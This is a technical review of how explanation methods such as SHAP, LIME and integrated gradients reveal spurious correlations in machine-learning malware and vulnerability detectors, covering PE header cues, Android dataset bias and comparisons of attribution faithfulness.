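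A missing Rich header is an unstable sign of malware, because it is much stronger evidence among programs built with Microsoft's tools than in a mixed collection. In Poslušný and Kálnai's full collection, a missing header is 4.6 times as common in malware as in clean files (26.8% against 5.8%). Without the programs built with tools such as Delphi and Go, it is 11 times as common (16.7% against 1.5%).

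How strongly a missing Rich header indicates malware also depends on how common malware is. Given how often the header appears in each class of the full collection, 82% of the files without it would be malicious if the two classes were equally large, but only 4.5% would be if one file in a hundred were malicious.

Reliance on high entropy depends even more on the choice of files. In Mohammed and Zhang's mix without packed benign files, the highest section entropy was one of TabNet's top three features in two of the five runs. It does not appear in any of the published top-three lists for the mixes in which 40% or 80% of the benign files were packed.

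Even slack bytes, which seem the clearest case of an irrelevant feature, are not always empty. Perasso and colleagues chose the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay as spurious from domain knowledge, and treat any nonzero attribution in these regions as confirmation that the model relies on a spurious correlation, without testing for causality or stability. They also point out that malware developers can use the unused space in a PE file. If an attacker has hidden code in the slack, those bytes are direct evidence of tampering. An installer's overlay can also contain data that the program needs.

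Some header fields affect behaviour but aren't signs of malice. In the mix where 40% of the benign files were packed, one of TabNet's leading features was a flag in the section table. Judging by its number, this flag allows writing to the section that contains the program's first instruction. It appears in 36% of the malware, 8% of the packed benign files and less than 0.1% of the unpacked ones. Many packers need this permission because they restore the original code inside that section, and clearing the flag would break those programs. So the flag indicates a way of packing, which legitimate developers also use.

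### Flaw or legitimate evidence?

One argument against relying on header fields is that an attacker controls the file and can give a benign-looking value to any field that can change without affecting the program. The DOS-header check on MalConv demonstrated this for one network. Arp and colleagues say a robust malware detector should pick up features related to malicious activity, and Perasso and colleagues argue that a model becomes less reliable if it gives more relevance to spurious regions than to code.

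How serious this is depends on how hard the change is for an attacker to make. A checksum is very easy to correct, because Microsoft provides a function that computes the right value for any program. A Rich header is easy to copy from another file, and some malware packers already do so. A valid signature is much harder to get because it requires a certificate and the matching private key, but that difficulty protects only detectors that verify the signature. Mohammed and Zhang's certificate features are short byte sequences, which an attacker could paste into a file without signing anything. The flaw in that case is how the detector measures the signature, which is itself good evidence.

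The argument for relying on header fields is that analysts use them too. Much of the credit in Coull and Gardner's network went to fields that experts also choose for engineered features, and Joyce and colleagues added the Rich header and signature details to the newest EMBER format. No static feature directly records what a program does. An imported function, for instance, shows what a program could call, and an attacker can hide it by looking up the function at run time. If every feature that an attacker can alter counted as spurious, a static detector would have very little left to use.

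However, an analyst who notices a missing signature can look for an innocent explanation, whereas a detector applies the weight it learned to every file. The resulting false alarms would mainly affect particular groups, such as hobbyists who don't pay for certificates. The same cue could therefore meet one of the standards that Bell and Wang describe, because a human would use it, and fail another, because it causes harm.

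Arp and colleagues resolve the dispute by judging a correlation against the detector's objective. A correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another, so they recommend that researchers define the objective in advance and check whether what the model learned fits it. If a company signs all its own software and wants to find foreign programs on its machines, a missing signature is a valid signal. If a vendor claims its product recognises malicious code, reliance on the same signal undermines that claim, even if the product is accurate. If a product has to withstand attackers who study it, its cues must also be hard to fake.

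A weakness of this approach is that a researcher can define the objective broadly enough to cover whatever the model has learned, so it matters that they define it before examining the model.

### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

Arp and colleagues identify spurious correlations as one of ten common errors in security research that uses machine learning. They looked for all ten in 30 papers from four leading security conferences over ten years. Six of the papers were about malware detection. The last column counts only papers in which the error was fully present.

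| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model uses artifacts that separate the classes | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test data | 10% |
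| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison leaves out simple or competing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measure hides errors that matter in use | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests or discusses realistic conditions | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model | 17% |

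Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had three or more of the pitfalls at least in part, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The reviewers also wrote to 135 authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

The count of six papers (20%) with spurious correlations is probably too low. Arp and colleagues report that reviewers often could not judge this pitfall and two others, because many papers made no attempt to explain their model's decisions. When in doubt, the reviewers also decided in the authors' favour. Sampling bias, a common cause of spurious correlations, is usually visible from a description of the data, and it was at least partly present in 90% of the papers.

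More recent research has similar problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 that use or study large language models. They judged that spurious correlations were present in four, partly present in one and likely present in 17, a total of 22 papers (31%). Only two of the 22 discussed the problem.

The pitfall was definitely present in a smaller share of papers than in the earlier review (5.6% against 20%), but this doesn't show an improvement. Evertz and colleagues counted likely cases separately, and a language model behind a commercial interface is harder to inspect than the models in most older studies. None of their six topic groups is malware detection, so the review describes practice in security research generally. In malware detection, recent work by Mohammed and Zhang and by Perasso and colleagues suggests that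 the issue is still open, though that work has the weaknesses already described.

### Android apps from two kinds of market

The best-known demonstration of such a shortcut in malware detection is Arp and colleagues' experiment on Android apps. Researchers often get these apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese markets. A researcher who takes benign and malicious apps from AndroZoo without checking their origin therefore gets two classes that also differ by market.

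To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. Each also had 1,000 malicious apps, which came from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina in one dataset and from Google Play in the other. They trained a linear classifier on each dataset with two sets of features. DREBIN's features include web addresses found in the app, while OPSEQS uses sequences of instructions.

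| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| DREBIN | Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| DREBIN | Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| OPSEQS | Precision | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| OPSEQS | Recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches. DREBIN's recall falls from 0.964 to 0.846, so it misses 154 of every thousand malicious apps instead of 36. Accuracy hardly changes because ten out of eleven apps are benign.

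In a linear model, the weights show directly which features matter. One of the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app was the address play.google.com. Apps in Google's store probably link to it often, for instance to ask for a rating, whereas apps in a Chinese market have less reason to. Arp and colleagues first wrote that this indicates the classifier had learned to distinguish apps by origin instead of distinguishing malware from benign software. In the shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), Arp, Quiring and colleagues wrote only that it suggests this.

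The softer wording is more accurate because the two datasets differ in more than the market. Malware in Google Play has passed Google's checks, so it may be harder to detect. The results for OPSEQS support this possibility, because its recall fell by more than DREBIN's even though instruction sequences contain no web addresses. Either the market can also be inferred from the code, or the malware from Google Play is harder to detect, or both. Testing the classifier trained on Chinese malware on the malware from Google Play, before and after deleting the address from the apps, would have helped separate these explanations.

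Arp and colleagues also ran a control in which all apps in a dataset came from a single market. DREBIN's F1 was 0.879 for Google Play, 0.838 for Anzhi and 0.807 for AppChina, so it can detect malware without relying on differences between markets. F1 was highest, at 0.885, for a random sample from all of AndroZoo, and they call this a clear sign of sampling bias.

In the control, the random sample's F1 was 0.006 higher than Google Play's, which is too small a lead to show a market shortcut. The main experiment had also tested DREBIN on Google Play apps alone, with the same numbers of benign and malicious apps, and its F1 of 0.886 differed from the control's Google Play result by 0.007. Two tests of the same design therefore differed by more than the random sample's lead. The evidence for a market shortcut comes mainly from the deliberately extreme dataset, where F1 was 0.970, and from the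 web address.

Raff and colleagues warned about the same problem in Windows research. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), most studies take their benign files from an installation of Windows, and some models then learn to detect the string "Microsoft Windows". *EMBER* cites PE-Miner, an early detector trained on 1,447 benign operating-system files and almost 16,000 malicious ones. Its designers aimed to catch over 99% of malware with under 1% false alarms. Test files from the same sources can't reveal such a shortcut, because it works on them too.

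### High scores without the necessary information

Another way to detect shortcuts, used in research on software vulnerabilities, is to ask whether the input contains enough information for the task. Arp and colleagues studied VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code. In its dataset, some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. A size of 32, for example, appears 116 times, 115 of them in safe pieces. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave high relevance to brackets, commas and the generic labels that stand for numbers, and Arp and colleagues concluded that the network relies on combinations of artifacts.

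However, the software replaces numbers with generic labels before the network receives the code, so the network can't recognise a buffer size of 32 directly and often lacks the information needed to tell whether data will overflow a buffer. A simple linear model that used only groups of three neighbouring tokens did better, finding 96.3% of the vulnerable pieces of code with false alarms at 2.9%, against 81.8% for VulDeePecker. High scores on this dataset therefore don't require understanding how the code works, though the two models may use different cues.

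Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, extend the argument to the most widely used datasets. In 88% of 81 papers from 2020 to 2024, a model had to decide whether a single function is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues found that for more than 90% of the functions, nobody can decide this without knowing how the rest of the program calls the function. For example, a function that divides by one of its arguments is dangerous only if another part of the program can pass it a zero. Yet a classifier that received only word counts scored about as well as leading models.

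The same reasoning applies to packed programs. If a packer has encrypted a program's code, a static detector that classifies the file correctly must be using some other part, such as the metadata. But that part may contain legitimate evidence, so we can conclude only that the accuracy doesn't come from the encrypted code.

### How to confirm a suspected shortcut

An attribution can suggest that a detector relies on a shortcut. To confirm this, researchers can edit the suspected feature in test files, match the sources of the malicious and benign files, or retrain the detector without the feature. These tests measure different things, as Arp and colleagues' experiment on code authorship shows.

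The task was to identify who wrote a program, using 1,632 files by 204 participants in a Google programming contest. Many participants paste their own template into every entry, including code that the entry never uses. When Arp and colleagues removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. Together, the two results show that the original models depended heavily on the templates, but that the task could be done almost as well without them.

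**Editing the feature** shows whether an existing detector's score depends on it. Coull and Gardner's checksum finding would be easy to test this way. An analyst could write the correct value into malicious files that have a zero checksum, set the checksum to zero in benign files, and score both sets again. These edits don't affect an ordinary program's behavior or its signature.

Other cues are harder to isolate. Removing a signature also shortens the file and removes part of the overlay, and unpacking a program to lower its entropy also changes its sections, imports and size. If a field's new values are chosen to lower the score, as in the DOS-header check, the test shows only that an attacker could exploit the field. Copying values from real files of the other class better tests how much the detector uses the field on ordinary files. An edit of similar size elsewhere in the file would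 show whether the detector reacts to any unusual change.

**Matching the sources** means choosing training and test files so that the suspected cue is equally common in both classes. This shows how well a detector can do without that cue. It can't show that losing the cue caused a drop in accuracy, because the matched files may be harder for other reasons, as with malware from Google Play. It also removes only the cues that researchers thought of. For example, after Mohammed and Zhang added packed benign files, certificate bytes became the leading feature.

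Their mixes also can't show whether the link between certificates and benign files is stable. When packed files made up 60% of the benign half, the leading certificate sequences appeared in about two thirds of the packed benign files and 3 to 6% of the malware, close to the shares in the other mixes. Similar shares are expected because all the mixes draw on the same collection. Testing stability requires files that someone else collected in another way.

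**Retraining without the feature** shows whether a new detector needs it to reach the same accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the old detector may still have relied on the feature, since the new one can use a substitute. The substitute may even contain the same information, as the signature features did for the build date in Raff and Kapoor's model. Removing the whole group of related features would avoid this but would also remove legitimate evidence.

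For a raw-byte detector, researchers would have to overwrite the region with the same value in every training and test file. This is simple for the checksum, which is a single field, but harder for slack bytes, because their number and positions vary between files and a constant filler would still reveal how much slack there is.

Without editing files or retraining the detector, researchers can compare its error rates on files that go against the suspected pattern, such as signed malware and unsigned benign programs, with its error rates on the rest. Eljamal and Hendawi did something similar when they grouped files by entropy and found many more false alarms in the highest-entropy group. Such a comparison shows which files the detector misclassifies more often, but not whether the cue itself or something that usually accompanies it is responsible. It also requires enough exceptions, because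 in a dataset with almost no signed malware, a few files would determine the result.

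## Do explanation methods agree, and do they track the model?

Explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. Researchers have tested which methods best reflect what a detector computes, but mostly on Android apps and PDF files. In the main comparison, Warnecke and colleagues ran six methods on four neural networks that they rebuilt from published designs. Integrated gradients, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need the network's parameters, while LIME, LEMNA and SHAP need only its outputs for altered copies of the input.

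| System | Task | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of yes-or-no features, such as permissions | 0.980 |
| Mimicus+ | PDF malware | 135 yes-or-no features of the document | 0.994 |
| DAMD | Android malware | The app's instructions, up to about 520,000 | 0.949 |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable source code | 50 tokens of code | 0.908 |

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" compared the ten features that each method ranked highest for each input, or fifty for DAMD, whose inputs are much longer. Some lists overlapped, but on VulDeePecker every method chose a different top ten. The code in one test case copies too much data into a buffer. Integrated gradients highlighted a call that fills another buffer. LIME counted that call as evidence against a vulnerability and highlighted the copying call.

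Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure contributions from different references. But an analyst who sees only one explanation can't tell whether another method would give a different one. To choose between methods, researchers have to test each one against the detector.

### Six criteria

Warnecke and colleagues propose six criteria for such tests:

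- Descriptive accuracy: the score for the predicted label falls quickly when someone removes the top-ranked features.
- Sparsity: most features get almost no credit, so an analyst has few to examine.
- Completeness: the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the attributions.)
- Stability: repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
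- Efficiency: the method is fast enough not to delay an analyst.
- Robustness: an attacker can't alter the input so that the explanation no longer reflects the prediction.

The table shows four of these, averaged over the four systems.

| Method | Area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
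| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

On this basis, they recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for anyone without access to the parameters.

Sparsity and efficiency matter for daily work. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 instructions credit above a fifth of the maximum, whereas LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions that much. LEMNA also took about an hour to explain the largest app. But neither criterion shows whether an explanation is right, since a method that always credited the same single instruction would be both sparse and fast.

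### What the deletion test measures

Descriptive accuracy comes closest to testing whether an explanation tracks the model. If a method ranks features $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ highest, and $c$ is the label the network chose, the measure is

$$\mathrm{DA}_k = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c,$$

the score for $c$ after those features have become zero. Plotting it for growing $k$ gives a curve, and a small area under the curve means that the score fell early.

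The earlier two-feature detector, for example, scores 0.9 with high entropy and a missing signature, 0.6 with only high entropy, 0.3 with only a missing signature and 0.2 with neither. If a method ranks entropy first, deleting the features in that order gives scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.47. If it ranks the signature first, the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.57. A lower average is better, so the ranking with entropy first does better on this test. The test uses only the order of the features, so credits of 0.5 for entropy and 0.2 for the signature get the same result as credits of 0.69 and 0.01.

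The averages hide large differences between systems. On the PDF detector, integrated gradients (0.206), LRP (0.213) and plain gradients (0.213) are almost level. On VulDeePecker, LIME (0.571) is slightly better than integrated gradients (0.574). The big gap is on DAMD, where integrated gradients and LRP have areas of about 0.5 and the other four methods range from 0.858 to 0.983.

SHAP's area on DAMD is 0.966, so deleting the instructions it ranked highest barely changed the score. Warnecke and colleagues don't compare the methods with a random order of deletion, so it is hard to say whether SHAP's ranking contained any information there. Alharbi and Syed plan to include this control in their work on EMBER2024. They also plan to test a single fixed ranking applied to every file, to find out whether explaining each file separately adds anything.

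Zeroing also can't test the importance of a feature the file lacks. If a detector flags a PDF because it has no title, the title feature is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing. A method that correctly attributes the detection to the missing title doesn't score any better for it.

A third difficulty is that deleting a feature may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The score can then fall because the input is strange, even if the feature mattered little. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that such tests are severely limited as measures of faithfulness.

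Adding features as well as removing them gives a partial check, which *PhilaeX* (2022) applies to PDF detectors. The removal test switches off the top-ranked features of a malicious file, which should change the verdict to benign after few removals. The addition test switches on the same features in a benign file, which should change the verdict to malicious. A feature that passes both tests affects the score in two different settings, so its effect is less likely to be an odd reaction to one altered file. However, a benign file with these features added can still be unrealistic.

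### Empty and unstable explanations

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP make altered copies of an input by setting random features to zero. Warnecke and colleagues found that these methods need some of the copies to receive the opposite label, and that 5% can be enough. In the Drebin+ data, at least 5% of the copies received the opposite label for 97.1% of malicious apps, but for only 31% of benign apps. SHAP's scores for one app were all zero.

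The paper also gives 32.6% and 24.2% for the same share of benign apps. The 31% figure fits best with its statement that 66.3% of all apps fall short, since only 5,560 of the 129,013 apps in the Drebin data are malicious.

The cause is an imbalance in the features. A few features can make an app look malicious, and random deletion often removes them. Deleting features from a benign app seldom makes it look malicious, so the copies all get the same label and the regression has no variation in labels to fit. This failure depends on setting deleted features to zero. If their values came from real malware instead, many more copies would probably get the opposite label.

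Using random copies of an input also makes explanations vary between runs. When Warnecke and colleagues explained the same inputs three times, the fraction of SHAP's top features shared by two runs was 0.257 on Drebin+, 0.411 on Mimicus+, 0.440 on VulDeePecker and 0.007 on DAMD, or about a third of one feature out of fifty on DAMD.

The overlap figures are not directly comparable, because shorter inputs produce more overlap by chance. Two random lists of ten from VulDeePecker's 50 tokens would have an overlap of 0.2 on average, so 0.440 is only about twice the chance level. For the 135 PDF features, the chance level is 0.07, so 0.411 is more than five times as high.

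Part of this instability comes from the number of samples. LIME and LEMNA used 500 copies per input, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions. More copies should make the results steadier, but the run would take longer.

### Artifacts in the data or in the baseline

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst would. For the PDF detector, the leading signs of malware were counts of JavaScript elements, which makes sense because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript. But the explanations also included the number of trailers (a standard structure near the end of a PDF) and the number of US-letter page boxes. The researchers call these artifacts of the dataset.

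The table shows how often four of the features that integrated gradients linked to malware occur in each class.

| Feature | Benign PDFs | Malicious PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript count | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Trailer count | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Object-ending count | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Average page position | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On equal numbers of malicious and benign PDFs, a rule that flags every PDF with JavaScript would be right 91% of the time. The same rule for trailers would be right 54% of the time, so trailers alone are at best a weak cue. Every document has an average page position, so its presence can't separate the classes, and a network couldn't have learned a spurious correlation from it.

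The baseline is a better explanation. Warnecke and colleagues give a vector of zeros as an example baseline for integrated gradients. Against that baseline, a feature that every document has can still receive credit, just as the letters "MZ" can in a Windows program. Such a feature may add a constant to every score, and part of the credit for trailers may reflect such a constant.

A similar doubt applies to Drebin+. Three features determined the verdict for several benign apps: a touchscreen, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet. Warnecke and colleagues note that these features are frequent in both benign and malicious apps, and conclude that together they form an artifact. The combination could still be more common in one class, but the paper doesn't report how often it occurs. Editing the three features in test apps, or using real apps as the baseline,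 would help show whether the combination is an artifact.

The paper concludes that all four systems rely on artifacts, but for DAMD it describes only instruction sequences from malicious functions, such as one that intercepts text messages.

### A second test of the PDF features

In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) trained another network on the same 135 PDF features and applied eight explanation methods to it, including two not yet covered here, DeepLIFT and occlusion. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for the input being explained with its activity for a reference input. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output.

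The table counts how many of each method's top ten features for malicious PDFs are also in the top ten of integrated gradients. Faithfulness here is the correlation between the attributions and the drop in predicted probability when the features are modified. The faithfulness scores are averages that may include tasks other than PDFs.

| Method | Features shared with integrated gradients | Faithfulness |
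|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 0.777 |
| DeepLIFT | 10 | 0.667 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 0.668 |
| SHAP | 6 | 0.171 |
| GradientSHAP | 3 | 0.746 |
| LIME | 1 | 0.217 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.676 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.105 |

Integrated gradients again scores much higher than SHAP. But occlusion and integrated gradients both score well and have only one feature in common, so different explanations can get high scores. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it computes attributions in almost the same way as the test checks them.

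GradientSHAP is nearly as faithful as integrated gradients, but seven of its top ten features are different. The two methods differ mainly in their baselines, so the choice of baseline may change which features rank highest.

Integrated gradients also gave different results in the two studies. In Warnecke and colleagues' network, the JavaScript counts ranked highest for malware. In Bhusal and colleagues' network, neither count is in the top ten, and the top three features are positions of images. Both networks were more than 99% accurate on the same kind of data. Warnecke and colleagues turned every feature into a yes-or-no value, which may explain the difference. If Bhusal and colleagues kept the original numbers, a position thousands of bytes into the file could get a large attribution simply because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline. Differences in the learned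 weights could also be responsible.

Bhusal and colleagues ran a sanity check that replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones. An explanation that tracks the model should then change completely. They define the score as the correlation between the attributions before and after, so a low value is good. But their table marks high values as better and gives integrated gradients the best score, 0.994, and LIME the worst, 0.134. The published description leaves two possibilities. The table may show a difference instead of a correlation, or the ranking may be reversed, in which case the integrated gradients attributions hardly changed when the parameters were randomized.

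Their stability measures conflict as well. Of the eight methods, integrated gradients produces the explanations that change least when the input changes slightly, but it is among the three worst on a measure that relates the change in the explanation to the change in the network's output.

### Sanity checks on Android detectors

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), Fan, Wei and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. Their main detectors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained these on five malware collections and 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, using 295 yes-or-no features such as permissions and function calls.

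For one malicious app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, and SHAP counted it as evidence against. Fan and colleagues measured agreement more generally with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two methods' feature lists. Two lists of five with one feature in common score 0.2. The average over all pairs of methods stayed below 0.3 on every dataset.

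Some of the low agreement is due to the length of LORE's rules, which contain only about three features for malware detection. The agreement score between a three-feature rule and a list of twenty features can't exceed 0.26, even if the list includes all three. But agreement was just as low for short lists, where this limit hardly matters.

Their stability test is stricter than running a method twice. They trained nearly identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations for the same app. LIME and SHAP generally scored about 0.85, and LEMNA scored below 0.4. Warnecke and colleagues' score for SHAP on Drebin+ was much lower, at 0.257, although both studies used versions of SHAP that rely on random copies. The difference is probably partly due to the number of features, because the same number of copies covers 295 features far better than several thousand. The studies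 also used different types of model, and a fixed random seed would raise the score too.

Fan and colleagues point out that stability alone can be worthless. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image, gives the same result every time without using any classifier. The malware equivalent would be a method that always lists the checksum, the signature and the entropy.

The study therefore also tests effectiveness by flipping the top-ranked features and checking whether the verdict changes. Flipping can add a feature as well as remove one, so unlike deletion it can test a feature whose absence mattered. Flipping enough of the features LIME ranked highest changed nearly every verdict. For malware detection, SHAP came fourth of the five methods. The study has no control with random features, and flipping up to 20 of 295 features might change some verdicts whichever features are chosen.

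All three comparisons rank LIME above SHAP on their tests of whether the top features matter. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a newer study of network attacks, found the reverse. SHAP had the highest average faithfulness for neural networks on four datasets, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. The study measured faithfulness by replacing features with their mean instead of with zero. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were run with fixed settings and gave identical results when repeated.

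The study then changed how the methods sample altered inputs and repair them to suit network data. Integrated gradients fell from second place to third. LIME's average dropped to −0.07, and its correlation changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. These rankings therefore depend heavily on how a study fills in missing features, and knowing which method was used does little to predict how well it will do on a new kind of data.

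### What carries over to PE files

None of Warnecke and colleagues' four systems reads PE files, and the usual PE detector uses boosted trees, not a neural network. The score from boosted trees changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradients. Integrated gradients, the method with the best results, therefore can't explain these detectors.

The poor results for SHAP don't carry over to these detectors either. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP, whereas TreeSHAP uses no random copies and gives the same answer every time. That removes the causes of the instability and the empty explanations. TreeSHAP might still do poorly in a deletion test, which would have to be run on PE data.

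Such a test would need a better way to delete features than setting them to zero. Zero means that something is absent in the Android and PDF data, but it is often a meaningful value for EMBER's features, such as the checksum and entropy. Replacing features with values from real files would avoid some of these problems, but the resulting combinations may still be unrealistic.

Comparisons on PE data are only beginning. Alharbi and Syed plan to compare TreeSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on EMBER2024 with deletion and insertion tests, repeated training runs and a count of empty explanations, but have published no results. Integrated gradients would explain a neural network and TreeSHAP a tree model, so differences between their explanations could come from the models. Alharbi and Syed also describe PaTEx, a 2026 method that groups similar files and fits a small decision tree to each group.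 In its designers' tests, PaTEx imitated a neural network more closely than SHAP and LIME did on three datasets, including a subset of EMBER. The small trees could still match the network's verdicts while using different features.

DAMD is the most relevant of the four systems to raw-byte detectors. It reads a long sequence of instructions and, like MalConv, uses an embedding, convolutions and max-pooling. Integrated gradients did well on DAMD in both accuracy and sparsity, which is mildly encouraging for the studies that apply the method to MalConv. But DAMD's input contains no headers, slack or overlay, which are the regions in dispute for PE files.

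DAMD also has a natural way to delete an instruction, which is to replace it with one that does nothing. A byte has no such neutral value. Writing zero over a byte creates a different file and doesn't take information away:

- In a header field, zero is a value like any other and may point the detector to a different conclusion.
- In text, a zero byte usually marks the end of a string.
- In code, it changes the instruction and can change how the processor reads the bytes that follow.
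- Over a longer stretch, zeros look like slack, which Perasso and colleagues found to receive a lot of credit.

If zeroing some code lowers the score, the cause could be the loss of the code or the new run of zeros. Using the padding symbol instead has a similar problem, because in training it appeared only after the end of a file. Deleting the bytes shifts everything after them, so MalConv's 500-byte blocks cover different content. Here too, it would be more informative to copy in bytes from other real files and make a similar edit elsewhere as a control.

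A perfect stability score is also weak evidence that an explanation of these networks is accurate. Integrated gradients would score 1.000 with either an empty file or a file of zeros as the baseline, although the credit it gives to slack bytes can differ greatly between the two. The studies of MalConv and BBDNN would be more convincing if they reported how much their top regions change with the baseline. Demetrio and colleagues, Coull and Gardner, and Perasso and colleagues each used a single attribution method, so nobody has measured agreement between methods on these networks.

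TreeSHAP has the same limitation, because its values change with the background data and, as Mohseni and colleagues found on EMBER, when duplicate features are added without changing the detector's accuracy.

Analysts who buy a detector usually have no access to its parameters. Warnecke and colleagues suggest querying the detector many times and training a copy on its outputs, so that methods like LRP can be run on the copy. In their test, the top ten features of the copy and the original overlapped by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for the PDF detector. This is more overlap than the black-box methods achieved, but four or five of the ten PDF features would still not be among the original's top ten.

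### Manipulated explanations

None of these tests accounts for an attacker who is trying to mislead the analyst. Warnecke and colleagues rate all six methods as weak on robustness, based on three published attacks. In one, the attacker alters an input so that the network misclassifies it while the explanation stays close to the original. In another, the attacker changes the explanation to whatever they want without changing the verdict. Both require access to the network's parameters.

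The third attack lets a dishonest model operator mislead LIME and SHAP. These methods query the model with altered copies of an input, which look unlike real inputs. The operator can recognise these copies and send them to a harmless substitute model, so the explanation describes the substitute. This requires control over how the system handles its queries.

The attacks on inputs were developed for images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an invisible amount. A yes-or-no feature can only switch from one value to the other, and a careless change to a program's bytes can stop the program from running. Warnecke and colleagues therefore consider the threat real but hard to assess for security systems.

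Explanations can also change when no one is attacking them. Alharbi and Syed cite a study by AL-Essa and colleagues on memory and network data, in which altering the inputs changed the attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients even when the predicted label stayed the same. AL-Essa and colleagues caution that KernelSHAP's random sampling may account for part of the change in SHAP. Anyone who suspects manipulation would first have to rule out random sampling as the cause by explaining the unaltered file several times.

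Which of these risks matters depends on who has access to the model. A malware author rarely has the parameters of a commercial detector, but can download those of a public model such as MalConv. A company that explains its own detector need not worry about a dishonest operator, because it controls the whole process. A customer who receives explanations from a vendor can't rule out a dishonest one without running the explanation method on the model.

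## Why can SHAP credit a feature the model does not use?

SHAP can credit a feature the detector does not use, even if the calculation is exact and nobody has tampered with it. This happens when features are related in the data and the analyst fills in missing ones with values that fit the known ones (conditional SHAP). Filling them in from unrelated files (interventional SHAP) avoids the problem, but the detector must then score combinations of values that may not occur in any real file. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which method gives the better explanation.

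### One detector, two datasets

Suppose a detector outputs 1 if a file's entropy is high and 0 otherwise. Half of all files have high entropy, so its average output is 0.5. The detector also receives a histogram feature, R, which records whether zero bytes are rare, but ignores it. The file to explain has high entropy and few zero bytes. Its score of 1 is 0.5 above the average, and SHAP distributes that 0.5 across the two features.

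The expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known, and the output is 1 once the entropy is known, whatever R is. The two rules give different expected outputs only when R alone is known. The conditional rule takes the average score of files with the same R. In a collection with many packed programs, 90% of the files with few zero bytes might have high entropy, which makes this average 0.9. In another collection, many programs might contain long stretches of plain text, which has few zero bytes but lower entropy, and the average might be 0.3. The interventional rule draws the entropy from any file, whatever its R, so it gives 0.5 for both collections.

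R's Shapley value is the average of what it adds before the entropy is known and what it adds afterwards. In the first collection, that is

$$\phi_R = \tfrac12(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.2.$$

| Rule and collection | Expected output with only R known | Credit for R | Credit for entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, first collection | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Conditional, second collection | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
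| Interventional, either collection | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The detector and the file are the same in every row. The lack of zero bytes did not affect this detector's output, but an analyst might conclude from the first row that it made the file look malicious, and from the second that it made the file look benign.

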